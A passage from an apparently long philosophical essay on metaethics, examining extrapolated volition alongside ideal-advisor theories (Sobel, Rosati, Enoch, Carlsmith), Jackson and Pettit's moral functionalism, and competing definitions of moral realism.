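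EV could easily get this case wrong, because greater self-control is one of its directions of extrapolation. If we extrapolate the player's decision-making and ask what the extrapolated player would do, the answer is to shake hands. Toby Ord's summary of the theory, in terms of what one would attempt if fully informed, has the same problem. EV can avoid this problem because its function evaluates possible states of the world, and Arbital describes the theory as being about what outcomes we should want. One outcome of the actual player walking over is an injured opponent. In the notation of the last section, the act *x* in *R*(*a*, *x*) is specified together with its circumstances, which include the player's temper. So EV should be read as an advice theory, even though phrases like "What if I had more self-control?" suggest the other reading.

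### Can anybody be fully informed?

An advisor has to understand the options, and some options may be impossible to understand together. David Sobel made this objection in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati made a related one in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In a later paper, Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses you could have, your advisor would need to know what each is like. But after a few, the advisor can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never been kissed. The same goes for a sheltered life in a religious community, which feels the way it does partly because the person living it has never seriously considered another one.

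One can try to avoid this problem by giving the advisor one life at a time, with amnesia in between, and restoring the memories at the end. It isn't clear that this helps, because the advisor would remember a sheltered life from the point of view of someone who has also been a sailor, a nun and a stockbroker, and would still have to decide which point of view to judge from.

Rosati's version concerns who the advisor would be. How a life strikes you depends on your character as well as your information, and different lives suit different characters. To appreciate all of them from the inside, you would need to change so much that it is unclear why the resulting person's preferences should be a guide to *your* good. Sobel (1994) raised a similar worry that an advisor who has become far superior to you might see your ordinary existence as you would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude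 that you would be better off dead.

Despite these problems, Sobel still thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts of well-being were the most plausible, though he didn't claim to have answered every objection. One reply is to require less of the improved person. Sobel points out that Bernard Williams required only that this person have no false beliefs, and that Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

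EV can make a similar reply, since "What if I knew more?" doesn't require anyone to know everything. EV is also a theory of rightness, and people can see that secretly murdering children is wrong without having had every possible experience. The objection is more serious when a moral question depends on weighing goods against each other. If Frankena was right to list both contentment and freedom as goods, whether it is right to trade some of one for the other may depend on what it is like to live with different mixtures of them. And if EV requires only more knowledge, its defenders have to say how much more, because the verdict might change at each stage.

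### Two arguments in two orders

An invented case illustrates the last section's closing worry that a person might reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order.

Nora has some savings. She can spend them on an operation that would restore the use of her brother's hand, or send them to a charity that would save the lives of several strangers. She is undecided, and there are two arguments that she hasn't heard yet:

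- Argument A is that suffering is equally bad whoever it happens to, so the fact that somebody is her brother can't make his hand matter more than a stranger's life.
- Argument B is that loving someone partly consists in putting them first, so a person who weighed everybody equally would have no brothers or friends in the sense that matters.

Whichever argument she heard first would convince her and change how she hears the other. If she accepts A first, she later explains away the appeal of B as family feeling, which she has learned to distrust. If she accepts B first, she later sees A as a rule for judges and governments that someone has wrongly applied to sisters.

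Call her undecided state *n*, the state in which she favours the strangers *i* (for impartial), and the state in which she favours her brother *p* (for partial). We can treat each argument as a function from the state she is in before hearing it to her state afterwards:

- A(*n*) = *i*, A(*i*) = *i*, A(*p*) = *p*
- B(*n*) = *p*, B(*p*) = *p*, B(*i*) = *i*

If Nora hears A and then B, the result is B(A(*n*)) = B(*i*) = *i*. If she hears B and then A, the result is A(B(*n*)) = A(*p*) = *p*. In both cases she starts with the same mind, hears the same arguments and makes no mistake about the facts, but the two orders lead her to opposite verdicts.

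Requiring a stable verdict doesn't help us choose between Nora's two end points. In Kelley's simplified definition, you ought to do something if you would choose it after considering enough facts that no further facts would change your choice. Both end points pass this kind of test, since repeating either argument doesn't change her verdict.

A better reply is that Nora hasn't finished learning. EV gives her more knowledge about herself, so she should also learn that she would have reached the opposite verdict if she had heard B first. Whichever verdict she had reached, she might then go back to being undecided, or decide that either use of the money is permissible, and both routes would end in the same view. But she might instead think that she was lucky to hear the better argument first. If she would think so after either route, the disagreement would remain. The outcome depends on Nora's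 psychology, and EV can't guarantee that both routes will end in the same view.

The remaining option is the rule from the end of the last section, which requires every acceptable route to agree. Philosophers of language use the same device, called supervaluation, for vague words such as "bald". For Nora, "It is right to pay for the operation" is then neither true nor false, while "It would be wrong to burn the money" is still true, because she would accept it on both routes. Oddly, if each route leads her to conclude that a different one of the two options is *required*, then "She ought to pay for the operation or she ought to send the money to the charity" is true, although neither half is true.

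Requiring unanimity also means that a single acceptable route can prevent a definite verdict, so a great deal depends on which routes count as acceptable. If one route in a million leads Nora to stop caring about children, then harming them is no longer definitely wrong, unless we have some reason to exclude that route. We could go by the majority of routes instead, but then we would need a way to weight them, and there is no obvious one.

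### Carlsmith on choosing the idealisation

Carlsmith's essay is mostly about this last problem. He had treated "idealizing subjectivism" as something like his best guess in metaethics. He defines it as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, and because, they would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation. The word "because" excludes the realist view that improved people would simply notice what was already valuable. EV fits the definition if we replace value with rightness, though EV also fixes the reference of the word "right", as described earlier.

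He first imagines an easy case, a robot with a slot in its program that contains the instruction to maximise paperclips. We could make the robot better informed and check the slot to confirm that its values hadn't changed. But we could also learn its values just by reading the slot, so we wouldn't need idealisation. Humans seem to have no such slot. Our beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealisation is supposed to turn the tangle into something definite. We therefore can't test an idealisation by asking whether it preserved our values, since our values are whatever the idealisation produces.

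Drawing on neuroscience from around 2011, Muehlhauser and Helm say that the brain has several systems for assigning value, including a "model-based" system that works out the results of actions and a "model-free" one that repeats whatever worked before. They suggest that our choices might be inconsistent because the cruder, model-free system interferes, in which case the model-based system could contain a hidden and more consistent set of preferences. They call this only a preliminary step. Even if the neuroscience is right, we would need a reason to identify a person's values with the output of one system. Their reason is that, on reflection, we would not endorse the other system's outputs, which again appeals to an idealisation.

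Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, to show how strange a fully informed person might be. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines that compute something he can't explain to ordinary Joe. He says it is a bit like happiness, but that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". Ordinary Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Either galaxy Joe can see something precious that ordinary Joe can't, or he has become an alien who shares Joe's name, and it is hard to say what would make one of these descriptions correct.

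His more ordinary example is a novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. You are an altruist, and you know that reading it would make you an egoist who is glad to have read it. Does your idealisation include reading it? Arbital's ban on arguments that hack the brain rules out rotating spirals, but it doesn't obviously rule out this novel.

Carlsmith raises two problems with letting people's actual attitudes decide which procedures to trust: these attitudes may conflict as much as the values they are supposed to sort out, and people can be wrong about which procedure to use. If you learn that your favourite way of reasoning would make you give up something you love, you may reasonably decide that the reasoning is at fault. Arbital appeals instead to the standards we *would* endorse, which allows for such mistakes but could be accused of circularity.

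Carlsmith considers two replies on behalf of the idealiser. The first is that the different procedures might all lead to roughly the same result. This is possible, but neither he nor anyone else discussed here gives evidence that they would. The second is that we might be able to tolerate the indeterminacy. Bald people exist even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a person must have to not be bald, and none of Carlsmith's remotely plausible idealised selves wants to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. That seems enough for some moral sentences to be true on EV, but it doesn't support Arbital's comparison with the number of apples on a table, because whether there are six apples isn't vague.

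Carlsmith thinks that he can consult his imagined selves as advisors but has to decide which of them to listen to, and that in some of these decisions he creates his values instead of discovering them. On that view, part of the answer to "What is right?" doesn't exist until somebody chooses, which is hard to reconcile with a function that is already fixed when the speaker asks.

### Why idealise at all?

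In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles these theorists to use any idealisation, even if we could settle on one. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows and a fresh battery helps the watch track it. But if the time were simply whatever your watch showed, there would be no point in changing the battery, since a slow watch would be right too.

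A realist who thinks that values are independent of us can say that information and calm reflection improve our judgement because they help us find out what is valuable, as an accurate watch helps us find out the time. A theorist who thinks that our attitudes *make* things valuable can't give this explanation. Enoch suspects that such theorists start from people's actual desires, notice that this gives terrible results, and idealise those desires to fix the results. He thinks that getting the right results is not a good enough reason to idealise, because many different theories could be made to give the same results.

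Enoch also considers the reply that idealisation matches how we justify our judgements of value. We do look for more information before trusting our desires, but he thinks we do this because we are, at least implicitly, realists who believe that the information helps us track something.

Sobel replies, for theories of well-being only, that the idealisation does track something independent, which is the ordinary facts about what each option would be like. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream you like best. The organisers might have you rinse your mouth between samples, make sure that you are equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first. These steps help ensure that you respond to the ice cream itself, and the organisers can take them without any idea of which flavour ought to win.

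In the same way, if you want something only because you have a false picture of it, in a sense you don't really want *it*. Sobel thinks this gives subjectivists a reason of their own to prefer informed desires. He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch had argued that only actual desires connect a person's good to the person as they are, but you need not feel alienated from butter pecan ice cream because you haven't tried it yet.

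This seems to answer Enoch for cases like Fred's box or the lemonade, but it covers only some of what EV does. The would-be avenger learns what revenge does to civilisations, which is information about the option, so Sobel's rationale applies. The person who wants to ban green shoes learns that their desire comes from bitterness and rejects it for that reason, without learning anything new about shoes or bans. Carlsmith similarly says that, among his own examples, only the man who loves a robot puppy he believes is real is straightforwardly mistaken about what he is getting. Most of the others involve rejecting a desire because of where it came from, or settling a conflict between desires.

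Another answer for defenders of EV comes from Enoch himself. Sobel reports Enoch's concession that his argument doesn't refute theorists who offer a *revised* account of value, one that keeps as much of our ordinary practice as possible and drops the realist assumptions behind it. This is very close to what Arbital means by rescuing rightness. We already accept that ignorance, unheard arguments and hidden bitterness can make a moral judgement wrong, so theorists who want to preserve our practice have a reason to correct for all three. But they then have to present EV as the best replacement for what people thought they were talking about, and a critic can ask whether so much has changed that it is no longer the same subject.

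Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, has argued that both sides overlook how many different purposes idealisation can serve. He thinks subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists have supposed.

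## Moral functionalism

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed moral functionalism, the last of the academic relatives of EV that Arbital lists. Their theory starts from moral words, whereas ideal-advisor theories start from an improved person. They think that "right" refers to whatever property fits what our community believes about rightness. They presented the theory in their 1995 paper *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation*, and Jackson developed it in his book *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). *Moral Functionalism* (Jackson and Pettit 2023) is a later defence.

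### From "pain" to "right"

Their model is a theory about words such as "pain". Everybody knows that injuries cause pain, that people in pain want it to stop, and that they tend to wince or cry out. Analytical functionalists think that these commonplaces define the word, so that pain is whatever inner state has these causes and effects. We can know what the word means without knowing what that state is. If neuroscientists discovered that in humans it is the firing of certain nerve cells, the word's meaning would not change.

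Jackson and Pettit treat moral words in the same way. They call our shared moral beliefs "folk morality", and sort them into three kinds:

- Input clauses go from facts that we can describe without moral words to moral claims. Killing is typically wrong, for example, and inflicting suffering is bad.
- Internal role clauses connect moral words to each other. Many people think that the best available option is always permissible, even if they deny that we always have to take it.
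- Output clauses connect moral beliefs to behaviour. People who come to believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Learning the meanings of moral words means mastering all three. Jackson and Pettit expect parents to recognise this, since parents point to examples of good and bad behaviour, show children how to reason about them, and make clear how someone who thinks an act is wrong should behave.

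### A toy folk morality

Suppose that folk morality consisted only of these three commonplaces:

1. Relieving pain is usually right, and inflicting it is usually wrong.
2. No act is both right and wrong.
3. People who believe that an act is right tend to do it, and people who believe that it is wrong tend to avoid it.

We can't define "right" just by pointing to this list, because the list contains the words "right" and "wrong". So we replace both words with variables that stand for properties:

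1. Acts of relieving pain usually have *P*, and acts of inflicting it usually have *Q*.
2. No act has both *P* and *Q*.
3. People who believe that an act has *P* tend to do it, and people who believe that it has *Q* tend to avoid it.

Call this whole list *T*(*P*, *Q*). The claim that some pair of properties makes it true is the "Ramsey sentence" of the theory, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. We can then define rightness for any act *x*:

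*x* is right if and only if there are properties *P* and *Q* such that *T*(*P*, *Q*) is true and *x* has *P*.

No moral words appear after "if and only if". A property fills the rightness role if, together with some partner, it makes the list true. Making paperclips doesn't fill the role, because relieving pain doesn't usually involve making paperclips. But increasing total happiness might fill it, with decreasing total happiness as its partner, if we generously assume that people tend to do what they think will increase happiness. Following rules that everybody could accept might fill it too, with breaking such rules as its partner.

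A longer list would rule out more candidates. For example, if we add that it is wrong to punish someone we know to be innocent, even to increase total happiness, then increasing total happiness no longer fills the role. A utilitarian will answer that we should drop the new clause once we have thought about it properly.

Jackson and Pettit's simplest argument for their theory is that real debates about utilitarianism follow this pattern. Critics say that utilitarianism gives the wrong verdict on punishing the innocent, demands too much by requiring us always to do what is best, and asks for motives that nobody could have. These objections concern the input, internal role and output clauses respectively. If utilitarians could answer all three, they would win the debate. Moral functionalism explains this, because they would then have shown that their theory makes true the clauses that give moral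 words their meaning.

A non-naturalist can explain this differently, by saying that our considered judgements are evidence about independent moral facts, so a theory that fits them all has as much support as a moral theory can get. The two sides would argue about utilitarianism in the same way but disagree about whether a theory that fits perfectly could still be mistaken. Jackson and Pettit make a better point against the non-naturalist when they ask what fixes the meaning of "right" if these clauses don't. Intending to use the word as other people do isn't enough, since people can fail to carry out an intention, and the word as others use it must also get its meaning from somewhere.

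The output clauses are puzzling, because somebody could apparently believe that an act has the property that fills the rightness role and not care. As van Roojen (1995) explains in a review of the 1995 paper, Jackson and Pettit answer that there are two ways to hold such a belief. One is intellectual, and involves understanding the analysis and applying it explicitly. The other is to have the right habits of inference and choice, which include tending to want and choose right options. Only the second way guarantees any motivation, so a paperclip maximiser could presumably believe in the first way that murder is wrong.

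### Mature folk morality

Our actual moral beliefs conflict with each other. For example, people's immediate reactions conflict across different versions of the trolley problem, in which you can save several people by causing one death. If the list of these beliefs contradicts itself, no properties can make it true, and nothing would be right.

Jackson therefore defines moral words by their roles in "mature folk morality", the theory that folk morality will become after debate and critical reflection, or would become if we continued the process and didn't go extinct first. He offers Rawls's reflective equilibrium as one account of how this reflection should proceed.

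Mature folk morality is an idealisation in the sense of the last section, except that Jackson improves a shared theory rather than a person. He therefore also has to say which improvements count. Denis Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, points out that debate might end in a "bogus" mature morality. For example, a government could wear down its opponents with propaganda for two centuries, until everyone agrees with it. Jackson would not want "right" to mean whatever fits the resulting theory. But then he has to appeal to how folk morality *should* develop, and "should" is one of the words we hoped to explain.

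Jackson's remarks don't remove the difficulty. In a passage Robinson quotes, he says that critical reflection is "by definition, what any theory should be subjected to", and that its details are a matter of debate. The definition of "right" contains no moral words only if we can describe critical reflection without normative ones. We could list the improvements in ordinary terms, such as true information, consistency and more time, as Yudkowsky does for EV, but we would then have to defend the list against the puzzles about orders of arguments and altruism-destroying novels.

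Robinson also doubts that our present moral words already refer to whatever the mature theory picks out. We can admit that some of our moral opinions need correction without accepting that a future theory determines what we are talking about now, just as an author can write in a preface that the book surely contains some mistakes without withdrawing any particular claim in it. Jackson himself describes the principles we *currently* accept as the benchmarks that make moral discussion possible.

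Jackson hopes that reflection would lead everybody to the same moral theory. If it wouldn't, he takes rightness to be relative to a "moral community", a group of people who would converge on one theory. Jackson and Pettit remain optimistic in 2023, on the grounds that philosophers would hardly write so many books on ethics if they had no hope of convincing anyone. But they accept that there may be several mature theories, with enough overlap for people to disagree genuinely about many moral questions, though not all.

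### The argument from supervenience

Jackson has a separate argument that moral properties are descriptive, meaning that we could in principle express them without moral words. It relies on supervenience, the principle that there can't be a moral difference without a descriptive difference. If one act deserves punishment and another doesn't, for example, there must be some other difference between them, perhaps in what the agents intended. Put step by step, the argument goes as follows:

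1. If two possible worlds are exactly alike descriptively, they are exactly alike morally.
2. Take any moral sentence, such as "Some lies are right", and consider every possible world where it is true. Describe each of these worlds completely in descriptive terms, and join the descriptions with "or". This gives one enormous descriptive sentence, probably an infinite one.
3. If the moral sentence is true in a world, the enormous sentence is true there too, because it includes a description of that world.
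4. If the enormous sentence is true in a world, that world is descriptively exactly like one where the moral sentence is true. By the first premise, the moral sentence is true there as well.
5. The two sentences are therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds. We can do the same for the word "right", and get an enormous descriptive phrase that applies to exactly the same acts as "right" in every possible world.
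6. If two phrases necessarily apply to exactly the same things, they pick out the same property.
7. So rightness is a descriptive property.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise, and Moore accepted something very close to it. The usual target is step 6. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and every triangle with three equal angles has three equal sides. No possible triangle has one feature without the other, but a side isn't an angle, so it seems natural to count two properties here. The non-naturalist can say the same about rightness and its enormous descriptive partner. (Parfit, who rejected Jackson's conclusion, thought that a normative fact couldn't be the same fact as a descriptive one.)

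Jackson answers that the triangle example involves two ways of thinking about one property. By a "property" he means a way things might be, and there is only one way for a triangle to be both equal-sided and equal-angled. He adds that an extra moral property would make no difference to our reasons for acting. If you know that an act will kill many people and save nobody, you have reason enough not to do it, and it would be odd to wait to learn whether it also has a property that only moral words can express.

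The argument seems to prove less than it first appears to. The conclusion follows if we count properties as coarsely as Jackson does, but a non-naturalist could accept it and restate their view in terms of facts or features counted more finely. The enormous phrase might also be just a list that doesn't describe anything right acts have in common, apart from being right.

Jackson and Pettit also treat supervenience as something their theory can explain. If moral words are definable by roles, the descriptive facts settle which properties fill the roles and which acts have those properties. Non-naturalists, who hold that moral and descriptive properties are distinct, have to explain why acts never differ in their moral properties without also differing in their descriptive ones.

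However, the explanation assumes that only descriptive properties can fill the roles. Functionalism about pain doesn't say whether the state that fills the pain role is physical, and a follower of Moore might say that an irreducible property fills the rightness role. Jackson and Pettit reply that this would be a mistake, because their definition already picks out rightness without moral words. Their reply is a bit quick, because "the property Moore wrote about in 1903" also contains no moral words, and nobody would take that phrase to show that Moore was wrong about the property. Van Roojen suggests that the requirement that the property be descriptive might come from an added premise of naturalism, in which case functionalism alone doesn't support it.

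### How EV differs

EV and moral functionalism fix the reference of "right" in different ways. For Jackson and Pettit, "right", "wrong", "fair" and "ought" get their meanings from a single pattern that includes all of them. EV ties a single question, "What is right?", to how the speaker makes decisions. Under EV, the belief that it is wrong to punish the innocent is part of the starting point for extrapolation and can be revised like any other belief. For a functionalist, that belief is part of the meaning of "wrong" if it survives into mature folk morality.

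The theories also differ on whose views count. Suppose Victor doesn't care about strangers, and no amount of information, argument or self-knowledge would change that. If he says "It is right to let strangers drown", his statement is true according to EV, because he is talking about what his own extrapolation would favour. A functionalist can say that Victor is wrong if he belongs to a community whose mature morality protects strangers.

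But this advantage depends on how we define the community. Jackson counts people as members of the same moral community only if they would converge on one mature theory, and Victor apparently wouldn't converge with the rest of us. As Robinson notes, the more questions reflection leaves unresolved, the smaller and more numerous the communities become. In the extreme case, each community has one member, and moral functionalism becomes very similar to EV.

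Reflection also has a different role in each theory. In Jackson's theory, people debate and revise a set of clauses, whereas in EV, reflection changes a mind, which might learn its own motives and gain self-control without ever stating a general principle. This makes EV more suitable for someone whose judgements are too complicated to summarise, but it leaves less for other people to check. We can ask whether a proposed principle fits our intuitions, but we can't ask this about the outcome of extrapolating Victor until somebody has at least a rough idea of what it is.

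### Is EV analytic or synthetic?

Jackson's functionalism offers a more exact way to separate the analytic and synthetic parts of extrapolated volition. Arbital describes extrapolated volition as "more synthetic", although it also uses the phrase "analytically identical".

In another passage that Robinson quotes, Jackson separates two claims. It is a priori, or knowable without observation, that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays the rightness role in mature folk morality. It is a posteriori, or knowable only with the help of observation, *which* property that is. EV has a similar structure with an extra stage:

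- "Right" refers to the result of extrapolating the speaker's mind. If EV is correct, this is a priori.
- The speaker's mind is *a*, where *a* stands for a complete description of it. Nobody could learn this just by thinking about the word "right".
- *R*(*a*, *x*) gives a certain verdict on a certain act *x*, such as eating cows. Once we have specified the mind, the act and its circumstances, and the extrapolation procedure, working out the verdict is a matter of logic.

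Arbital gives two reasons for its label, our ignorance of our own minds and our lack of computing power, but only the first is a good one. A sum with a trillion trillion terms might be too long for anyone to calculate, but its answer still wouldn't depend on observation. Someone with a complete description of *a* and unlimited time could work out the rest by reasoning alone.

EV makes "right" rigid, so "analytically identical" also needs some care. In Kripke's example, we introduce the word "metre" for the actual length of a particular stick in Paris. We then know without measuring it that the stick is one metre long, but this isn't a necessary truth, since somebody could have heated the stick and made it longer. Likewise, according to EV, you can know from the meaning of "right" that your extrapolated volition favours what is right. But if you had taken the murder pill, your extrapolated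 volition might have favoured something else. The sentence "My extrapolated volition favours what is right" is analytic in the sense that understanding it is enough to know that it is true, but unlike "Bachelors are unmarried" it isn't true in every possible situation. To make it so, we have to say "my *actual* extrapolated volition".

### Can several properties fill the role?

The toy theory left two candidates for rightness, which is a problem if the real theory does too. Michael Smith raised a sharp version of this problem, known as the permutation problem, in *The Moral Problem*. Looking back on the book, Smith describes himself as following Jackson, David Lewis and Pettit in asking what our ordinary moral concepts are and whether anything falls under them. But he objects to defining all the moral words at once by replacing them with variables.

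The difficulty is clearest with colours. One commonplace about colours is that orange is between red and yellow. If we replace the colour words with variables, we get "*P* is between *Q* and *R*". This remains true if we swap *Q* and *R*, so it doesn't determine which is red and which is yellow. Adding that red things normally look red to people doesn't help, because yellow things normally look yellow. Most of what we know about colours just from knowing the words relates them to each other or to how they look, and we can permute the colours without making any of it false.

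Something similar could happen with moral words. Suppose our only commonplaces were that fair acts are usually right, that kind acts are usually right, and that people tend to do what they believe is fair or kind. These would all still be true if we swapped fairness and kindness. But folk morality also contains input clauses, such as van Roojen's example that lotteries are often fair. Nobody thinks that lotteries are often kind, so this clause distinguishes the two properties. Moral functionalists therefore have a better answer than functionalists about colour, as long as they can include enough such clauses.

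How many Jackson and Pettit can include depends on where they draw the line between moral and other words. Van Roojen asks what they should do with "reasonable" and "rational". If these count as moral words, they must become variables too, which makes it easier to find several sets of properties that fit. If they don't, the definition of "right" may contain normative words, and it is no longer clear that the definition reduces the moral to the natural.

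The problem can also arise without any swapping. Suppose that both pairs of properties make the short version of the toy theory true: increasing and decreasing total happiness, and following and breaking rules that everybody could accept. Suppose also that punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot increases total happiness but breaks such a rule. By the definition above, the punishment is right, because it has the first property of a pair that fits. By the matching definition of "wrong", it is also wrong, because it has the second property of the other pair. This contradicts our second commonplace, that no act is both right and wrong.

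To avoid the contradiction, we have to require that only one set of properties fits. Van Roojen's summary of the 1995 paper includes this requirement, although he asks what would justify it. If more than one set fits, we could use supervaluation, as we did for Nora, and count an act as definitely right only if it is right on every set. Jackson and Pettit mention that we may have to live with "a degree of indeterminacy".

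### Zangwill's objection

The answer to the permutation problem relies on input clauses, and the philosopher Nick Zangwill denies that these are part of the meaning of moral words. In *Against analytic moral functionalism* (2000), he argues that the clauses are substantive moral claims, not analytic truths. One such claim is that all human beings have equal moral standing. The Nazi leader Hermann Göring rejected it and was loyal only to some human beings. Zangwill thinks Göring was terribly wrong, but not confused about a concept the way someone who believes in married bachelors is.

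This is a strong objection to making any particular input clause true by definition, but Jackson and Pettit don't need to do this. They only need properties that fit folk morality near enough, so someone can reject a clause and still use "wrong" with its ordinary meaning if they accept enough of the others. Göring presumably had ordinary views about stealing from friends. Their a priori claim is that right acts have whatever property fills the role in mature folk morality. Göring could have accepted that and been mistaken about what mature folk morality contains.

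The reply works less well if we change the example. Imagine someone who rejects one clause after another, for reasons we can follow, until hardly any are left. At some point Jackson and Pettit have to say that this person has changed the subject. Many people would feel that we are still disagreeing with them about what is wrong, and perhaps more seriously than before. Jackson and Pettit consider a similar worry, that the meaning of "impermissible" stays the same while we argue about whether some kind of killing is impermissible. They answer that verdicts and meanings are closely linked, and that any theory of moral language must allow that some apparent disagreements are merely verbal. This is true, but theories can differ in how many disagreements they make verbal, and in which ones. (In the best-known example of this kind, Moral Twin Earth, the disagreement is between whole communities;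 Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, argue that it poses no special problem for theories like Jackson's.)

Lane (2018), in *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge*, argues that moral functionalism and several other theories face a dilemma. The basic moral claims that these theories treat as a priori are either not knowable a priori or too indeterminate for the theories' purposes. For example, "Killing is typically wrong" might be a truism, but we can't infer much from it about euthanasia or war. Competent speakers could reasonably dispute a version that was more informative about those cases.

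EV largely escapes Zangwill's objection because it doesn't build any particular moral claim into the meaning of "right". On EV, Göring was asking what his own extrapolated decision-making would favour, and he might have answered wrongly without any conceptual confusion. But if his extrapolated decision-making would have favoured the same policies, he answered correctly. Zangwill meant Göring to be an example of someone who understood the question and got it wrong, and EV gives that result only if extrapolation would have changed Göring's mind.

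### The sense in which the theory is realist

Jackson and Pettit divide moral realism into two claims. The cognitivist claim is that moral words ascribe properties, so that wrong acts have something in common beyond the fact that we call them wrong. The realist claim is that some things actually have these properties. Their theory includes the cognitivist claim but not the realist one. They had already allowed in the 1995 paper that the beliefs we express with sentences like "This is right" might be "massively mistaken".

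Whether realism is true therefore depends on whether any properties fill the roles. Suppose we adopt a very demanding output clause, which requires that believing an act has the property entail wanting someone to do it. Perhaps no property satisfies this clause. Someone could then accept moral functionalism and conclude, as an error theorist does, that nothing is right.

Jackson and Pettit would rather relax the clause. Atoms were supposed to be indivisible, but when physicists split the atom, people sensibly decided that atoms are just very hard to split, rather than that there are none. Jackson and Pettit think we can make similar adjustments to moral words if we need to. They also think J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, must have tacitly accepted something of the kind, since he argued in the first part of his *Ethics* that there are no moral properties and then discussed moral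 questions.

But the case of atoms is easier than the moral one. Physicists could study atoms while they changed their minds about them, which helped the word keep referring to the same thing. Robinson similarly argues that someone who believes nothing can burn under water is still talking about water, because there is a natural kind for the word to refer to. He doubts that moral words have anything similar to fix what they refer to. If they don't, relaxing the clauses until some property fits may save moral realism by changing what we mean.

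Jackson and Pettit are optimistic mainly because moral language helps people who live together to settle competing claims, and they find it hard to believe that it could do this if moral words picked out nothing. This inference isn't safe by itself, since belief in a god who punishes cheats might also help people to cooperate. It is more convincing when combined with their account of *how* moral words help. There have to be properties that it is good for communities to promote, people have to be able to reason about them, and beliefs about them have to affect behaviour. These conditions correspond to the input, internal role and output clauses. Jackson and Pettit suggest that we could even reach their analysis by asking how moral thinking arose, just as we might work out what money is from how it developed. Pettit gave a longer history of this kind in *The Birth of Ethics*, and Pettit (2024),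 in *Reply to Critics of The Birth of Ethics*, responds to challenges to the book's naturalistic moral realism.

Moral functionalism is a different theory from the view that morality has a social function. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher treats ethics as a social technology that our ancestors developed because their limited concern for one another kept causing conflict. He counts a change in moral practice as progress if it helps ethics serve its function better. "Function" here means a purpose, as in "the function of the heart is to pump blood", whereas in moral functionalism it means a place in a pattern of beliefs. Someone could accept Kitcher's history of ethics and still be an error theorist who thinks that the technology works through useful falsehoods, or accept Jackson and Pettit's analysis of "right" and think that morality arose by accident and has never benefited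 anyone.

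## Cognitivism and two definitions of moral realism

Jackson and Pettit's theory and EV are both cognitivist, but both leave open whether anything is right or wrong. The claim that moral statements can be true or false does not imply moral realism, since error theorists accept the claim and reject realism. People who discuss EV often make this invalid inference. An error theorist and a realist can agree about what "Murder is wrong" means and disagree about whether it is true, just as two astronomers can agree about what it would take for the solar system to have a ninth planet and disagree about whether it has one.

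### From cognitivism to minimal realism

To get from cognitivism to realism, we need another premise:

1. Moral sentences can be true or false.
2. Some moral sentences are true.
3. So moral realism is true.

This argument is valid under Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's definition of moral realism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. He counts people as realists if they think that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. The conclusion just combines the two premises. His definition is deliberately undemanding, and in *The Many Moral Realisms* (1986) he even counts some subjectivists as realists. If "Murder is wrong" meant "I disapprove of murder", it would report a fact about me and be true.

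The second premise must cover only sentences that ascribe a moral property to something, since error theorists accept "Murder is not wrong".

The first premise requires more than a willingness to use the word "true". Some non-cognitivists say "It's true that murder is wrong", but they mean no more by this than by "Murder is wrong", which they take to express an attitude. *Debate morality is objective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them to religious liberals who say that God exists and mean that there is love in the world. These non-cognitivists can assert every sentence that a realist asserts, but they disagree with the realist about what the sentences mean.

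### What EV needs for the second premise

If EV is correct, the first premise follows, because "murder is wrong" is a claim about the output of a function, and such claims can be true or false. The second premise also requires that the extrapolation have an output and that some acts satisfy it.

The extrapolation might have no output because the speaker's verdicts depend on the order of the arguments, as Nora's did. But the second premise is false only if this happens for every moral question, since minimal realism requires only one true sentence.

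An extrapolation could also have a definite output that favours nothing. Suppose that Ivan cares about his family and his country, but the more he learns and the longer he thinks, the less he cares about anything, until he is indifferent between all possible states of the world. According to EV, when Ivan says today that it is right to feed his children, his statement is not true. He uses "right" to mean a particular property, but nothing has that property. Ivan is in the position that error theorists think we are all in. Few people are likely to be like Ivan, but that is a claim about psychology, which the definition of "right" doesn't guarantee.

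A more determined error theorist will say that EV's sentences aren't moral sentences. Chemists once thought that burning wood released a substance called phlogiston. When they found that burning wood takes in oxygen, they concluded that phlogiston didn't exist, rather than redefining it as the absence of oxygen. Yudkowsky thinks that rightness is like heat, which people still believed in after they discovered what it was, but an error theorist thinks that it is like phlogiston. A commenter on *Against asking if AIs are conscious*, a 2025 LessWrong post, makes the same objection in terms of ordinary language. The commenter says that extrapolated volition shares some features with what people call "right", but that it doesn't follow that people have been talking about extrapolated volition without knowing it.

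Showing that the function is well-defined doesn't answer this objection. Someone who makes it can agree that the function exists and that secret murder fails its test, while denying that failing the test is what people have always meant by "wrong". If the ordinary meaning requires moral truths to be independent of everybody's attitudes, then EV supports the second premise only if its truths are independent in this way too.

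### The stronger definition

Many philosophers build this independence into the definition of realism. Ronald Milo introduced the term "stance-independent" for it in *Contractarian Constructivism* (1995), and Russ Shafer-Landau made it central to his *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003). Shafer-Landau holds that the standards that fix the moral facts are not made true by anyone endorsing them from any point of view, actual or hypothetical. Sharon Street uses a similar definition when she attacks realism. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she takes realists to hold that some evaluative truths are independent of all our evaluative attitudes.

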